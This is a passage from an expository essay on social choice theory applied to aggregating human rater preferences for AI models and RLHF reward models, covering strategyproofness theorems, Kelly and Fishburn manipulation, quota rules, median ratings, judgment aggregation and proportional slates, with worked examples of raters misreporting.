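| Favourites rule | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | Kelly, Fishburn, Gärdenfors |
| Pareto rule | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | Kelly, Fishburn |
| Condorcet rule | {a} | {a, b, c, d} | Kelly, Fishburn, Gärdenfors |
| Top cycle | {a} | {a, b, c, d} | Kelly, Fishburn, Gärdenfors |
| Uncovered set | {a} | {a, b, c} | Kelly |
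| Bipartisan set | {a} | {a, b, c} | Kelly |

Every rule in the table except the uncovered set is set-monotonic. The uncovered set always contains the output of a smaller set-monotonic rule, the minimal covering set, and returns a single response only when that rule does. Adding responses in this way can't create a Kelly gain, so the uncovered set is safe too. With up to four responses and no majority ties, it also rules out Fishburn gains.

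In the five-rater example, a wins every majority vote whatever the two minority raters report. The top cycle therefore stays {a} even if they bury a beneath c, but honest rankings can't get their favourite, b, into the set either. The result would be the same if 501 of 1,000 raters ranked a first and 499 ranked b first.

The bipartisan set is more selective than the top cycle but easier to manipulate. Brandt and Brill give a profile of five raters and five responses in which the bipartisan set is {a, b, c}. One rater ranks the responses d≻e≻a≻b≻c. By falsely ranking c above b, this rater reverses a three-to-two vote between them, and the bipartisan set grows to include all five responses. This is not a Kelly gain, because the final choice might change from a to c, but it is a Fishburn gain, because the rater prefers both d and e to everything in the old set. The top cycle contains all five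 responses whether or not the rater lies.

### Why the top cycle stands out

Brandt and Lederer prove that the top cycle is the only rule that meets the following conditions when the number of raters can vary and their rankings are strict:

- The output depends only on the majority margins. The margin of x over y is the number of raters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x.
- Copying every rater the same number of times doesn't change the output.
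- Every non-empty set of responses is the output for some profile.
- No rater can obtain a Fishburn gain by misreporting.

The top cycle meets the last condition. Suppose a lie shrinks the top cycle, and the rater prefers every response left in it to every response removed. The rater's honest report already supported the remaining responses against the removed ones, so if the remaining responses all beat the removed ones after the lie, they also did before it. The honest top cycle would then have been the smaller set, which contradicts the assumption that the lie shrank it. A similar argument covers lies that bring in new responses.

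If the third condition requires only that each response can be the sole output, a few other rules become possible, including the Condorcet rule. Brandt and Lederer show that if such a rule also treats all responses alike, every response in its output beats every response outside it. The top cycle is the smallest such output. None of these rules uses the size of a majority, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1.

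A developer who reduces comparison data to majority margins therefore has very few ways to prevent Fishburn gains. The theorem doesn't cover the favourites rule or the Pareto rule, because margins alone don't show who ranks a response first or whether a preference is unanimous.

The top cycle's main drawback is that it can contain a response like d, which everyone likes less than some other response. Brandt and Lederer consider this tolerable because it should seldom happen in large groups, and because most real elections have a Condorcet winner, which is then the only member of the top cycle. A developer could also remove such responses. Like safety filtering, this has to happen before the top cycle is computed to preserve protection against Fishburn gains.

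### Rules that cautious raters can manipulate

Early results on cautious raters were discouraging. In 1977, Kelly, in *Strategy-Proofness and Social Choice Functions without Singlevaluedness*, and Salvador Barberà independently proved that every rule based on a collective preference is trivial or allows Kelly gains if the collective strict preference is transitive. Such a rule derives one preference relation from the reports and, from every possible list of candidates, returns the responses that the relation ranks below no other on the list.

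The top cycle avoids this theorem because no single collective preference explains its choices. In the three-rater cycle, it returns only a from the list {a, b}, so the group would have to prefer a to b. But when c is also available, the rule returns all three. Kelly suggested that the theorem could be read as a criticism of requiring a collective preference.

Barberà's *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* proves a second 1977 theorem, that any rule satisfying a unanimity condition and leaving little to chance is either dictatorial or manipulable. Later work states the requirement about chance in terms of positive responsiveness, meaning that a tied response becomes the sole output as soon as one rater ranks it higher. Rules with this property almost always return a single response, so the theorem has little bearing on rules meant to return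 sets.

Berzi and colleagues prove that, with at least three responses, some rater can safely manipulate the Borda rule knowing only what the output will be if they report honestly. Suppose a rater holds b≻a≻c and learns that c will win. Reporting a≻b≻c gives a one more point and b one fewer, and leaves c's score unchanged. The output then either stays {c} or changes to {a, c} or {a}, both of which the rater prefers. With at least four raters, the same result holds for every rule that adds up points for positions and gives first place more points than second.

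Letting raters reject responses works better against poorly informed raters. Berzi and colleagues study negative plurality, the rule that returns the responses with the fewest last places. With at least four responses, a rater who knows only the honest output cannot safely manipulate for a Kelly gain. Fishburn gains are easier to get. A rater who learns that only their least favourite response is missing from the set can rank their second-worst response last instead. This always removes the second-worst response and keeps the worst one out if the number of raters minus one is not a multiple of the number of responses, as with 1,000 raters and four responses.

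### Do strategyproof rules have to return large sets?

In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer argue that rules that prevent Kelly gains return unreasonably large sets. They prove three theorems, all of which allow ties in raters' rankings of responses.

| Rules covered | Minimum size | Consequence of ruling out Kelly gains |
|---|---|---|
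| Those that use only how many raters put each response in each position | Four responses and three raters, or five responses and two raters | The output sometimes contains a response that is worse than another for some raters and better for none |
| Those that use only how many raters prefer each response to each other one, and never return a response of that kind | Three responses | The output always contains at least one of each rater's favourites |
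| All those for which each response can be the sole output | Three responses and four raters | The output sometimes contains a Condorcet loser, a response that loses every majority vote |

These theorems no longer hold when every ranking is strict. In that case, raters cannot make a Kelly gain by misreporting their preferences under the bipartisan set, and it excludes both kinds of bad response, although it can leave out some raters' favourites. Indecisiveness is therefore a problem mainly when raters are indifferent between some responses.

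Selecting a Condorcet loser is also less of a problem when the developer wants a set of acceptable responses. Suppose 510 raters hold a≻d≻b and 490 hold b≻d≻a. Response b loses to both a and d by 510 votes to 490, so it is a Condorcet loser. But almost half of the raters like it best, and a model that presents every reasonable answer should probably include it.

A response may be acceptable even if everyone prefers another. If d is a slightly clumsier version of c, showing or permitting both does little damage. But if a later step picks only one, every rater is worse off with d than with c.

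The reason each response belongs to the set matters more than the set's size. In the earlier group of 1,000 raters, 600 hold a≻d≻b≻h, 399 hold b≻d≻a≻h, and one ranks the harmful response h first. If the acceptable answers are a, b and d, the top cycle returns only a. The Pareto rule returns {a, b, d, h}, which includes the compromise d that the favourites rule misses, but a single rater is enough to keep h in the set. As more people take part, unanimous preferences become rarer, and the Pareto rule may end up accepting nearly every candidate. The top cycle, by contrast, shrinks to one response when a bare majority agrees, and it grows when majority preferences form a cycle, even if few people support some of the responses.

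Large sets also leave more of the decision to whoever picks the final response. As with the favourites rule, the protection can fail once raters can predict that choice. Suppose the first rater in the three-rater cycle learns that the product team would pick c from {a, b, c}. Reporting b≻a≻c then replaces the rater's worst response with their second choice, so even the most cautious rater would lie.

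## What changes when the whole set is shown or permitted at once?

Some models present the whole set in one answer, and some developers use the set as a boundary on what the model may say. In both cases nobody picks a single response later, so raters don't have to guess how that choice would turn out and can have preferences about the set itself. If raters judge each response separately, a strategyproof rule can then treat all raters alike and keep out one person's harmful favourite.

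### Separable preferences and voting by committees

A rater has separable preferences if they consider each response either good or bad to include, whatever else the set contains. In symbols, for every set X and every response y outside X, the rater prefers X ∪ {y} to X exactly when they prefer {y} to the empty set ∅. The simplest case is additive preferences, where the rater gives each response a positive or negative value and judges a set by the total. If a is worth 3 and b is worth −1, the rater ranks {a} first, then {a, b}, then ∅, then {b}.

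In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) proved that, when raters have separable preferences, a rule is strategyproof and can return every set of responses, including the empty one, if and only if it has the following form. Each rater names their best set, which is the list of responses they consider good. Each response has its own committee, a list of winning groups of raters, and enters the output if everyone in some winning group approves it. A winning group remains winning when more raters join it.

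The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that raters may rank the outcomes in any order. Two responses form four sets, counting the empty one, and four sets can be ranked in 24 orders. Only 8 of those are separable.

If the rule treats all raters alike, only the number of approvals matters. Each response then has a quota and enters the set if at least that many raters approve it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using a minimum level of support to find the Overton window, which is a quota of this kind. Quotas may differ between responses, so a developer could require more support for a riskier answer.

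Quota rules are strategyproof when raters have separable preferences. A rater's report on one response has no effect on any other response, so a rater who lies can only remove responses they consider good, by withholding approval, or add responses they consider bad, by approving them. Making these changes one at a time turns the honest output into the dishonest one. Because the rater's preferences are separable, each change makes the set worse for them, so lying never gets them a better set.

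Quota rules also avoid the dilemma posed by the Duggan–Schwartz theorem, where a strategyproof rule that treated raters alike had to include every rater's favourite. In the earlier group of 1,000 raters, nearly everyone found a, b and d reasonable, and one rater liked the harmful response h best. If people approve what they find reasonable, a quota of 50 approvals returns {a, b, d}, which includes the compromise d, although nobody ranked it first, and leaves out h. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem defines manipulation for raters who will end up with one response from the set.

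But approvals don't record how strongly raters feel. Suppose there are three raters, three responses and a quota of two. Each rater approves a different response, valuing it at 5 and each of the others at −1. No response gets two approvals, so the set is empty and worth 0 to every rater, although the full set would be worth 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 to each. With three or more responses, every rule in the family except a dictatorship sometimes returns a set when all raters would prefer the same other set.

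Two of these raters could also trade approvals. If each approves the other's favourite as well as their own, both responses enter the set, which is worth 4 to each of them and −2 to the third rater. Strategyproofness protects only against lies that one rater tells alone, so it doesn't rule out this trade. It does make the trade fragile, because either rater would do even better by withholding the promised approval.

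### Median ratings

A developer who collects ratings instead of approvals can also use a quota rule. Suppose an odd number of raters score each response from 0 to 10, and the developer accepts every response whose median score is at least 6. The median is at least 6 exactly when more than half of the raters give a score of 6 or higher, so this rule counts such a score as approval and sets the quota at a bare majority. For a lower quota of 50 raters, the developer can check whether the 50th-highest score is at least 6.

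A threshold on the average score doesn't have this protection, because a rater can move the average by exaggerating, as in the earlier ratings example.

The argument assumes that raters want to include exactly the responses they would honestly score 6 or higher. A rater who thinks a response deserves a 5 but still wants it included has a reason to report a 6. The developer can reduce this problem by telling raters that 6 means "good enough to include".

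### When the value of a response depends on the others

Raters often care about combinations. *Comparing Voting by Committees According to Their Manipulability* (Arribillaga and Massó, 2017) describes a department choosing new professors. A voter thinks x and y are the two best candidates, but they work in similar areas, so for variety the voter prefers hiring x and z to hiring all three.

Similar answers can have the same effect. Suppose there are three raters and a quota of two, and b′ is a shorter version of b. Rater 1 most wants {a, b} and finds b′ redundant next to b, but would want b′ if b were missing. Rater 2 approves a and b′, and rater 3 approves only a. If rater 1 honestly approves a and b, the output is {a}. If rater 1 also approves b′, the output is {a, b′}, which rater 1 prefers to {a}.

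Arribillaga and Massó allow raters to rank sets in any order, and compare quota rules by the range of preferences under which a rater could ever gain from lying. With three or more raters, the most manipulable quota rules are those in which every quota is above one and below the number of raters. These rules are all equally manipulable by this measure, so a developer can't use it to choose between a quota of 5% and one of 50%. In the least manipulable rules, each response needs either a single approval or everyone's. These rules are hard to recommend for a large group, because any rater can add a harmful response if one approval is enough, or block a good one if approval must be unanimous.

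Responses also depend on each other if the model refuses to answer when the set is empty because no response reaches its quota. Suppose there are two responses, a and b, three raters and a quota of two approvals. Rater 1 considers a good, b bad and refusal worse than b, so this rater ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as {a}, {a, b}, {b}, refusal. Rater 2 approves only b, and rater 3 approves neither.

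| Rater 1's report | Approvals for a | Approvals for b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a (honest) | 1 | 1 | Refusal |
| Approve a and b | 1 | 2 | {b} |

Rater 1 gains by approving a response they think is bad. Their preferences aren't separable, because adding b to {a} makes the set worse, but adding b to the empty set makes it better.

Changing the quota doesn't solve the problem in general. Raters may disagree about how bad a refusal is. If any opinion about it is possible, they can rank {a}, {b}, {a, b} and refusal in any of the 24 possible orders, even if each rater's value for {a, b} is the sum of their values for a and b. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that every strategyproof rule that can produce at least three of these outcomes is a dictatorship. The theorem still applies if the set must contain at least one response, because raters with additive preferences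 can rank {a}, {b} and {a, b} in any of the six possible orders.

Limits on the set can give raters a reason to misreport even when they judge each response separately. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, study rules that can return only some sets, such as those above a minimum size or below a maximum. In one of their examples, the output can contain at most one of two responses, a and b. Rater 1 would like both and prefers a to b, while raters 2 and 3 want only b. Each rater is asked to name their favorite allowed set, and a response needs all three votes to be included. If rater 1 honestly names {a}, neither response is chosen. If rater 1 names {b} instead, the output is {b}, which rater 1 prefers to nothing.

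Barberà and colleagues prove that any strategyproof rule must still be a form of voting by committees, but the committees for different responses must be compatible. If one response can appear only alongside another, the raters must decide on the two together, while a response that no limit affects can keep its own vote. If raters can have any separable preferences, almost every limit leaves only dictatorial rules. Restricting them to additive preferences allows more rules in some cases, because it excludes raters who, for example, prefer a to b when each is shown alone but prefer {b, c} to {a, c}.

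Separability is a stronger assumption when the set limits what the model may say. It requires that the benefit or harm of permitting one answer not depend on which others are permitted, so it fails if users who can't get one answer ask for another instead. Raters who think only of their own use judge the set by its best member, so a larger set never makes them worse off. They have no reason to withhold approval from any answer, and the developer therefore learns nothing from their approvals.

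### When somebody picks one response after all

A quota rule can lose its protection against manipulation if a later step picks a single response from the set. Suppose there are three raters and a quota of two. Rater 1 finds both a and b acceptable but prefers a, rater 2 approves only a, and rater 3 approves only b. Honest approvals produce {a, b}. If rater 1 withholds approval from b, the output shrinks to {a}. This is a Kelly gain, so rater 1 benefits from lying even without knowing how the single response will be chosen. A rater who liked a and b equally would gain nothing from the lie.

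When a single response will be picked from the set, a rater's preferences over sets are no longer separable, meaning that whether a response is good to include depends on what else is in the set. A rater who maximises expected utility gains from adding a response that is better than the set's probability-weighted average and loses from adding one that is worse. With three responses, for example, adding the middle one helps if the set contains only the worst and hurts if it contains only the best.

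Karmokar and colleagues illustrate these preferences with an example in which, with the labels changed, a rater values a, b and c at 3, 2 and 1. The rater expects them to be picked from the full set with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and with the same relative odds from any smaller set. Adding b to {a} lowers the set's value from 3 to 2.4, but adding b to {a, c} raises it from about 1.57 to 1.7.

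For raters like this, the earlier theorem from *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences* (Barberà, Dutta and Sen, 2001) leaves only rules controlled by one or two fixed raters, even though raters report their preferences over sets directly.

As in voting by committees, raters can tell the developer which sets they prefer. The difference is in what happens to the set afterwards, and whether a rule that treats all raters alike can be strategyproof depends on this.

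Telling voters the odds that each response will be drawn from the chosen set does little to prevent manipulation. *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences for conditional expected utility maximizers* (2025) studies voters who all start with the same probabilities over the alternatives and adjust them to whichever set is chosen. With three or more alternatives and almost any starting probabilities, only dictatorial rules are strategyproof and respect unanimity. Equal probabilities are an exception, and they again allow rules based on two fixed voters. A language model that samples from the acceptable set at its base model's odds would normally fall under the general result, since those odds are rarely equal.

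### Principles linked by logic

A developer may ask raters to accept or reject principles instead of responses. Principles can be logically connected, which may make quota rules less suitable than they seem. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) discuss a university committee that should grant tenure exactly when a candidate is good at both teaching and research. The table applies the same structure to a model that should answer a question exactly when the answer would be both useful and safe.

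| | Useful? | Safe? | Should the model answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each rater is consistent, the majority verdicts contradict each other. One remedy is premise-based voting, where raters vote only on usefulness and safety, and the results determine whether the model should answer. In this case it would answer, but Rater 3, who thinks it shouldn't, can prevent this by falsely calling the answer unsafe. The other remedy is conclusion-based voting, where raters vote only on whether the model should answer. Nobody can gain by misreporting their view, but the developer doesn't learn the raters' reasons, which a model would need to handle new questions.

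Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a rater who disagrees with the group's verdict on some statement can reverse that verdict by misreporting their views, perhaps on other statements. They prove that a rule prevents this exactly when the verdict on each statement depends only on what raters think of that statement and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection. Quota rules meet both conditions, but on linked statements they can return inconsistent verdicts or leave some statements undecided.

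Their impossibility theorem applies when all the statements are connected, directly or through a chain of other statements, as in the table. Suppose the rule allows raters to submit any consistent and complete judgments, always returns consistent and complete verdicts, and can accept or reject each statement whose truth isn't settled by logic alone. If no rater can manipulate the rule, one rater dictates every verdict.

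Raters who can manipulate a decision don't always have an incentive to. Rater 3 has an incentive to lie only if the final decision matters more to them than an accurate verdict on safety. Raters who care about the reasons have no incentive to lie under premise-based voting. Dietrich and List show that if everyone cares only about the outcome, strategic voting leads premise-based and conclusion-based voting to the same result. Raters may also want a verdict they don't believe. An oil company's owner might accept that carbon emissions warm the planet but not want a committee to conclude this, because it would lead to higher taxes. Commercial or political interests could affect model raters in the same way.

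The most practical way to avoid the problem is to leave some questions undecided. If a statement needs at least m of n votes to be accepted, the verdicts are always consistent when m > n − n/z, where z is the size of the largest set of statements that conflict only when all of them are taken together. In the table z is 4, because the two premises, the rule connecting them to the conclusion, and the rejection of the conclusion can't all be true, although any three of them can. With 1,000 raters, a statement would need 751 votes. With ten premises, z would be 12 and a statement would need 917 votes, so a longer list of connected principles would probably leave more of them undecided.

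Majority voting also works if the raters can be arranged in a single line so that, for every statement, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. Dietrich and List cite the hypothesis that group discussion can bring people closer to this pattern, in which they agree on what they disagree about. A developer who collects separate judgments online couldn't count on that effect.

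### Slates that represent raters in proportion

A model can't list every acceptable answer if there are dozens. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using rules that pick a small, fixed number of answers, which the model could present as bullet points. The simplest is approval voting, which returns the k responses with the most approvals, breaking ties in a fixed order. It is strategyproof for raters who want as many of the returned responses as possible to be ones they like, because approving a response they dislike can only help that response, and withholding approval from one they like can only hurt it.

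However, approval voting can ignore large minorities. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example in which five voters approve a, b and c, and four approve only d. Approval voting fills a slate of three with a, b and c, so four of the nine voters approve nothing in it.

Proportional approval voting corrects this by giving less weight to each additional response a rater approves. A slate earns 1 point from a rater for the first response they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The slate with the most points wins. Raters who already have a response they like on the slate have less influence over the remaining choices, which gives them a reason to hide what they like.

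Peters illustrates this with five voters and a slate of three. Three voters approve w, x and y, and two approve w, x and z (letters changed from the original). One of those two then reports approving only z.

| Slate | Points if everyone is honest | Points after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| {w, x, y} | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| {w, x, z} | 8.17 | 7.33 |
| {w, y, z} or {x, y, z} | 7.50 | 7.00 |

The lie replaces y with z in the slate, so this rater now approves all three responses instead of two. The popular responses w and x remain because the other four raters support them. Voting theorists call this tactic free riding. The rater only has to know which responses are popular enough to win without the rater's support.

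Peters proves that no rule can avoid this problem while representing groups even in a very weak sense. The theorem concerns rules that return exactly k responses, where k is at least 3, there are more than k candidates, and the number of raters is a multiple of k. No such rule meets all three of these conditions:

- **Proportionality:** suppose any two raters approve either the same responses or entirely different ones. If at least 1/k of the raters approve c and nothing else, c is in the slate.
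- **Strategyproofness:** a rater can't keep every approved response already in the slate and gain another by leaving approved responses off their ballot.
- **Weak efficiency:** a response that nobody approves is never in the slate if at least k others have some support.

The proof begins with three raters who approve {w, x}, {y} and {z} respectively. Proportionality requires a slate of three to include y and z. The last place goes to w or x, and we can assume it goes to w. Suppose the second rater now approves w as well as y. Peters shows that z must stay in the slate, and that w and y must stay too, because otherwise this rater could get both by hiding their approval of w.

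Next, let the first rater approve only x. Proportionality requires x and z, so the last place goes to w or y. It can't go to w, since the first rater could then have gained x and kept w by hiding their approval of w, so the slate must be {x, y, z}. Repeating these two moves with different raters and responses eventually gives a profile where the raters approve {w, x}, {y} and {w, z} and the slate is {w, x, y}. The third rater can now hide their approval of w, which brings back the first profile and its slate {w, y, z}. That slate contains both responses the third rater likes, so the rule isn't strategyproof. Peters found the argument with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether logical requirements can all be true together, and then simplified it by hand.

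The condition on the number of raters matters because the solver found rules that are exceptions to the theorem for some small groups. With at least k² raters, a slightly stronger form of proportionality removes these exceptions. It guarantees a place to a response whenever more than 1/(k + 1) of the raters approve only that response, whatever the others approve. For example, with 1,000 raters, four candidates and a slate of three, a rule that meets this requirement must include any response that more than 250 people approve and who approve nothing else. Every such rule is open to free riding or sometimes includes a response that nobody approves.

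With slates of two and an odd number of raters, approval voting avoids the conflict between strategyproofness and representation. It is strategyproof, and in any group of at least half the raters who all approve some response, at least one rater approves something in the slate. The conflict may also disappear when responses lie on a scale, such as from most direct to most cautious, and each rater approves an unbroken stretch of it. Peters's computer search found no impossibility for small cases of this kind, but no rule is known to work in general.

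*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) reports that approval voting is the only strategyproof rule among those that score slates by adding up points from each ballot. A developer who wants proportional slates might therefore settle for a rule that is strategyproof for only some raters. In *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022) study elections where voters approve parties and one party can win several seats, much as one viewpoint might fill several places in a slate. They prove that proportionality and strategyproofness also conflict there for every rule that treats voters alike.

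Delemazure and colleagues then require only that voters with no approved party in the result can't gain by lying. Most common rules fail even this test, but Chamberlin–Courant approval voting, which maximises the number of voters with at least one approved party, passes it. This weaker guarantee doesn't cover free riders like the rater who hid their approval of w and x, because an honest ballot already gave that rater two approved responses.

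## What changes when raters report less than a full ranking?

Developers rarely ask for a full ranking. They usually collect a few pairwise comparisons, a list of approved responses, a score or a written comment. If every rater still has a full ranking in mind, asking for less of it doesn't remove the reasons to be strategic, because raters still choose what to report and care about the result.

### A theorem about every kind of report

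Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers any procedure in which people's choices determine an outcome without the use of chance. Gibbard called such a procedure a game form. Each rater i picks a report from a set Sᵢ, which may contain rankings, ticks, numbers or texts, and a function g turns the reports into an outcome in a set X:

g : S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → X

A report is dominant for a rater if, whatever the others report, no other report would give this rater a better outcome. A rater with a dominant report can submit it without guessing what the others will do. Gibbard proved that in any procedure with at least three possible outcomes, either one rater is a dictator, who can obtain any possible outcome by choosing the right report, or at least one rater could rank the outcomes in a way that leaves them with no dominant report.

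The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a special case of the general result, but it is enough to prove it. Suppose every rater has a dominant report for each ranking. The developer could then ask for rankings and have a program submit each rater's dominant report. This creates a ranking rule under which nobody can gain by giving a false ranking, because the program would only submit a different report, which can't do better than the dominant one. Every outcome x is still attainable. If some set of reports produces x and all raters rank x first, they can switch one at a time to their dominant reports without changing the outcome, because switching to a dominant report never makes a rater worse off. By Gibbard–Satterthwaite, the ranking rule has a dictator.

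This dictator has the same power in the original procedure. Suppose the dictator submits the dominant report for a ranking with x first, but the others submit reports that produce a different outcome, y. If the others all ranked y first, they could switch one at a time to their dominant reports without losing y. Everyone would then be submitting a dominant report, so the outcome would have to be x, a contradiction. According to *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009), Gibbard's own proof begins with the same ranking rule.

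When raters report only which responses they approve of, a rater can have no dominant report. Suppose the developer returns the response with the most approvals and breaks ties alphabetically, and one of five raters has the ranking a≻b≻c.

| Approvals from the other four raters | Result if this rater approves only a | Result if this rater approves a and b |
|---|---|---|
| a: 2, b: 3, c: 0 | a | b |
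| a: 0, b: 2, c: 3 | c | b |

In the first case, the rater does best by approving a but not b. In the second, a can't win and the rater has to approve b to stop c from winning, so no single report is best in both cases.

Letting the model sample its answer doesn't do much to prevent manipulation. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the earlier result on lotteries from rankings to any finite set of possible reports. It shows that only mixtures of the kind already described can give every rater a dominant report whatever their utilities.

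### When more than one report is honest

Both reports in the table are sincere, because in each the rater prefers every approved response to every rejected one. The rater never has to lie, but still has to guess what the other raters will do to choose between the two reports.

As Vlek points out, a game form doesn't specify which report is honest, so manipulation is undefined until someone assigns an honest report to each ranking. A developer can do this in the instructions to raters. "Approve only your favourite" and "approve your top two" each turn approval voting into a rule based on rankings, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies to that rule. "Approve every response you find acceptable" is less definite, because a ranking doesn't show which responses the rater finds acceptable, and nobody else can tell if the rater raises their standard to help a favourite.

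Written comments leave even more room for manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could convert free-form feedback into formal preferences, such as a partial ranking or a numerical score. A rater who wants the direct answer to win could list every real flaw in the cautious answer and mention none in the direct one. Every sentence would be true, but the resulting scores would overstate the difference the rater sees. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting people choose between formats, including imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9". Gibbard's theorem still applies, because the choice of format is part of the report.

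### When the output is a set

Gibbard's theorem, like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, assumes that raters may rank the outcomes in any order. So when the outcomes are sets and raters can rank them only in certain ways, neither theorem rules out strategy-proof rules such as quota rules.

When raters will end up with one response from the set, the Duggan–Schwartz theorem can be extended to some procedures that collect less than a full ranking. The theorem itself covers only rankings, so this result has to be derived. If the instructions specify the honest report for each ranking, the procedure can be treated as a rule that takes rankings and returns a set of responses. If that rule meets the theorem's other conditions, some rater can gain by submitting the report that would be honest for a different ranking.

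The number of responses raters are told to approve can affect which version of the theorem applies. Suppose five raters approve responses and the developer returns every response tied for the most approvals. Four raters rank a≻b≻c and one ranks b≻a≻c. If they approve only their favourites, the output is {a}, as residual resoluteness requires. If they approve their top two, a and b tie with five approvals each, so residual resoluteness fails. The second version of the theorem still applies, because any response can be the sole output and no rater's favourite is always included.

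For example, suppose five raters each approve two responses, and four of them give a and b three approvals each and c two. The fifth rater holds a≻b≻c. Honestly approving a and b produces {a, b}, while approving a and c produces {a}, which is a Kelly gain for that rater. If the form also accepts a single approval, the rater can get {a} by approving only a, without misstating any preference.

### Averages and medians

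Scores carry more information than approvals, but they let raters exaggerate. In the earlier example from Conitzer and colleagues, where three raters think a response deserves 3, 6 and 6, the first rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. To lower it to their preferred 3, they would have to report −3, which the scale doesn't allow.

The other two raters can exaggerate too. If each reports 9, the average of 0, 9 and 9 is 6, exactly what they want. The first rater already reports the lowest possible score, so he or she can't bring the average back down. This rater is therefore worse off than if everyone had reported honestly, which would have given an average of 5.

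The median stays at 6 when the first rater reports 0. Conitzer and colleagues note that the median is strategyproof if a rater's only goal is to move it closer to the score they believe is right. Such a rater has single-peaked preferences over the final score, so the earlier argument about the median length applies here too. Another way around Gibbard–Satterthwaite, listed in Shah's lecture notes, is to require payments that depend on what people report.

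*Aggregation* discusses a wider family of rules called generalised medians, which add fixed scores to the raters' own before taking the median. If the developer adds two zeros to scores of 3, 6 and 6, the median falls from 6 to 3. With three raters, adding two zeros always selects the lowest score, so one rater can veto a response but nobody can gain by exaggerating.

The protection disappears if the developer uses medians to choose between responses. Suppose the response with the highest median wins.

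| | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Median | 6 | 7 |

Honest scores make b the winner. If rater 1 gives b a 0 instead of the 7 they believe it deserves, b's median drops from 7 to 5 and a wins, which rater 1 prefers. A rater who only wanted accurate scores would have had no reason to lie, but rater 1 cares about which response wins, so their preferences over b's median aren't single-peaked around 7. Comparing each median to a fixed cutoff avoids this problem because the responses then don't compete. With three or more possible winners, Gibbard's theorem implies that no other way of combining scores would prevent this manipulation without making one rater a dictator.

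### A few comparisons from each rater

Raters who answer fewer questions have fewer chances to mislead. A minority rater in the five-rater example has the ranking b≻a≻c. If the developer shows this rater only one pair, drawn at random, the rater has a reason to lie only if the pair is a and c. The other two pairs include b, the rater's favourite, so the honest answer already helps it.

Even then, which answer is better for a rater depends on how the other raters answer. Suppose 15 raters each compare one pair of responses, with five raters for each of the three pairs, and the developer returns the response with the most wins, including any ties. The minority rater compares a and c.

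| Wins from the other 14 raters | Result if this rater picks a (honest) | Result if this rater picks c |
|---|---|---|
| a: 6, b: 6, c: 2 | {a} | {a, b} |
| a: 5, b: 4, c: 5 | {a} | {c} |

Lying helps in the first case and produces the rater's worst outcome in the second. The rater can decide whether to lie without knowing individual answers. It may be enough to know that hardly anyone likes c, which is easy to guess if c is evasive. Conitzer and colleagues accept that raters might have less incentive to manipulate if they don't know other people's preferences or the rule itself. They add that developers often can't guarantee this ignorance, any more than they can guarantee computer security by keeping a system's design secret.

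Spreading comparisons thinly also gives each answer more weight. Dai and Fleisig observe that only a small subset of evaluators sees each alternative. One false answer shifts the result by 0.1 percentage points if 1,000 people compare the same pair, but by 20 points if only five do. A limit on comparisons per person also fails if one person can open several accounts, which social choice theorists study as false-name-proofness.

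The developer's choice of which pairs to show can remove some raters' reasons to lie and give other raters new ones. Suppose the developer never shows a with c. Raters can then no longer rank a below c, and the Bradley–Terry fit sets the difference between a's and b's scores from their direct comparisons. But a different lie becomes useful. If 6 of 10 raters pick a over b, and 7 of 10 pick c over b, the reward model scores c highest. One of the seven might have the true ranking a≻c≻b. By falsely picking b over c, this rater lowers c's share to 6 of 10, and c's score falls to the same level as a's.

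### When a label on one prompt affects another

A label in RLHF can affect the model's answers to prompts that the rater never saw, whereas a ballot affects only its own election. Dai and Fleisig define an alternative as a prompt together with a response, because the reward model has to score every such combination. They describe each text by a list of features and treat a rater's reward for it as a weighted sum of those features. A reward model of this kind learns one set of weights and uses it for every prompt and response.

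Suppose the two responses in each pair differ only by one unit of caution, and the reward model has a single weight w for caution. The Bradley–Terry fit sets w to ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of all comparisons that the more cautious response wins. The developer collects 100 comparisons about cooking and 100 about medication, each from a different rater.

| | Cautious answer wins on cooking | Cautious answer wins on medication | p | w |
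|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 30 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| Ten cooking raters switch to the cautious answer | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 52.5% | +0.10 |

When w changes sign, a strongly tuned model switches from direct answers to cautious ones on both topics. The ten raters may actually prefer direct cooking advice but care far more about caution on medication, which nobody asked them about. They change the model's medical advice by exaggerating how much they like caution in recipes. The switch in the table takes ten people, but each false answer moves w by about 0.02 in the direction the rater wants.

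Each prompt in this example has only two responses, so a separate majority vote on each prompt would be strategyproof for raters who judge the prompts separately. The shared weight removes this protection. It also makes honesty ambiguous again, because the ten raters' answers misreport their views on cooking advice but accurately report how cautious they want the model to be overall. If the model can only be cautious everywhere or direct everywhere, voting for the policy they prefer is a dominant strategy for raters, whichever pair of responses they see. With more features, the model has more than two possible policies, and Gibbard's theorem applies if raters may rank these policies in any order.

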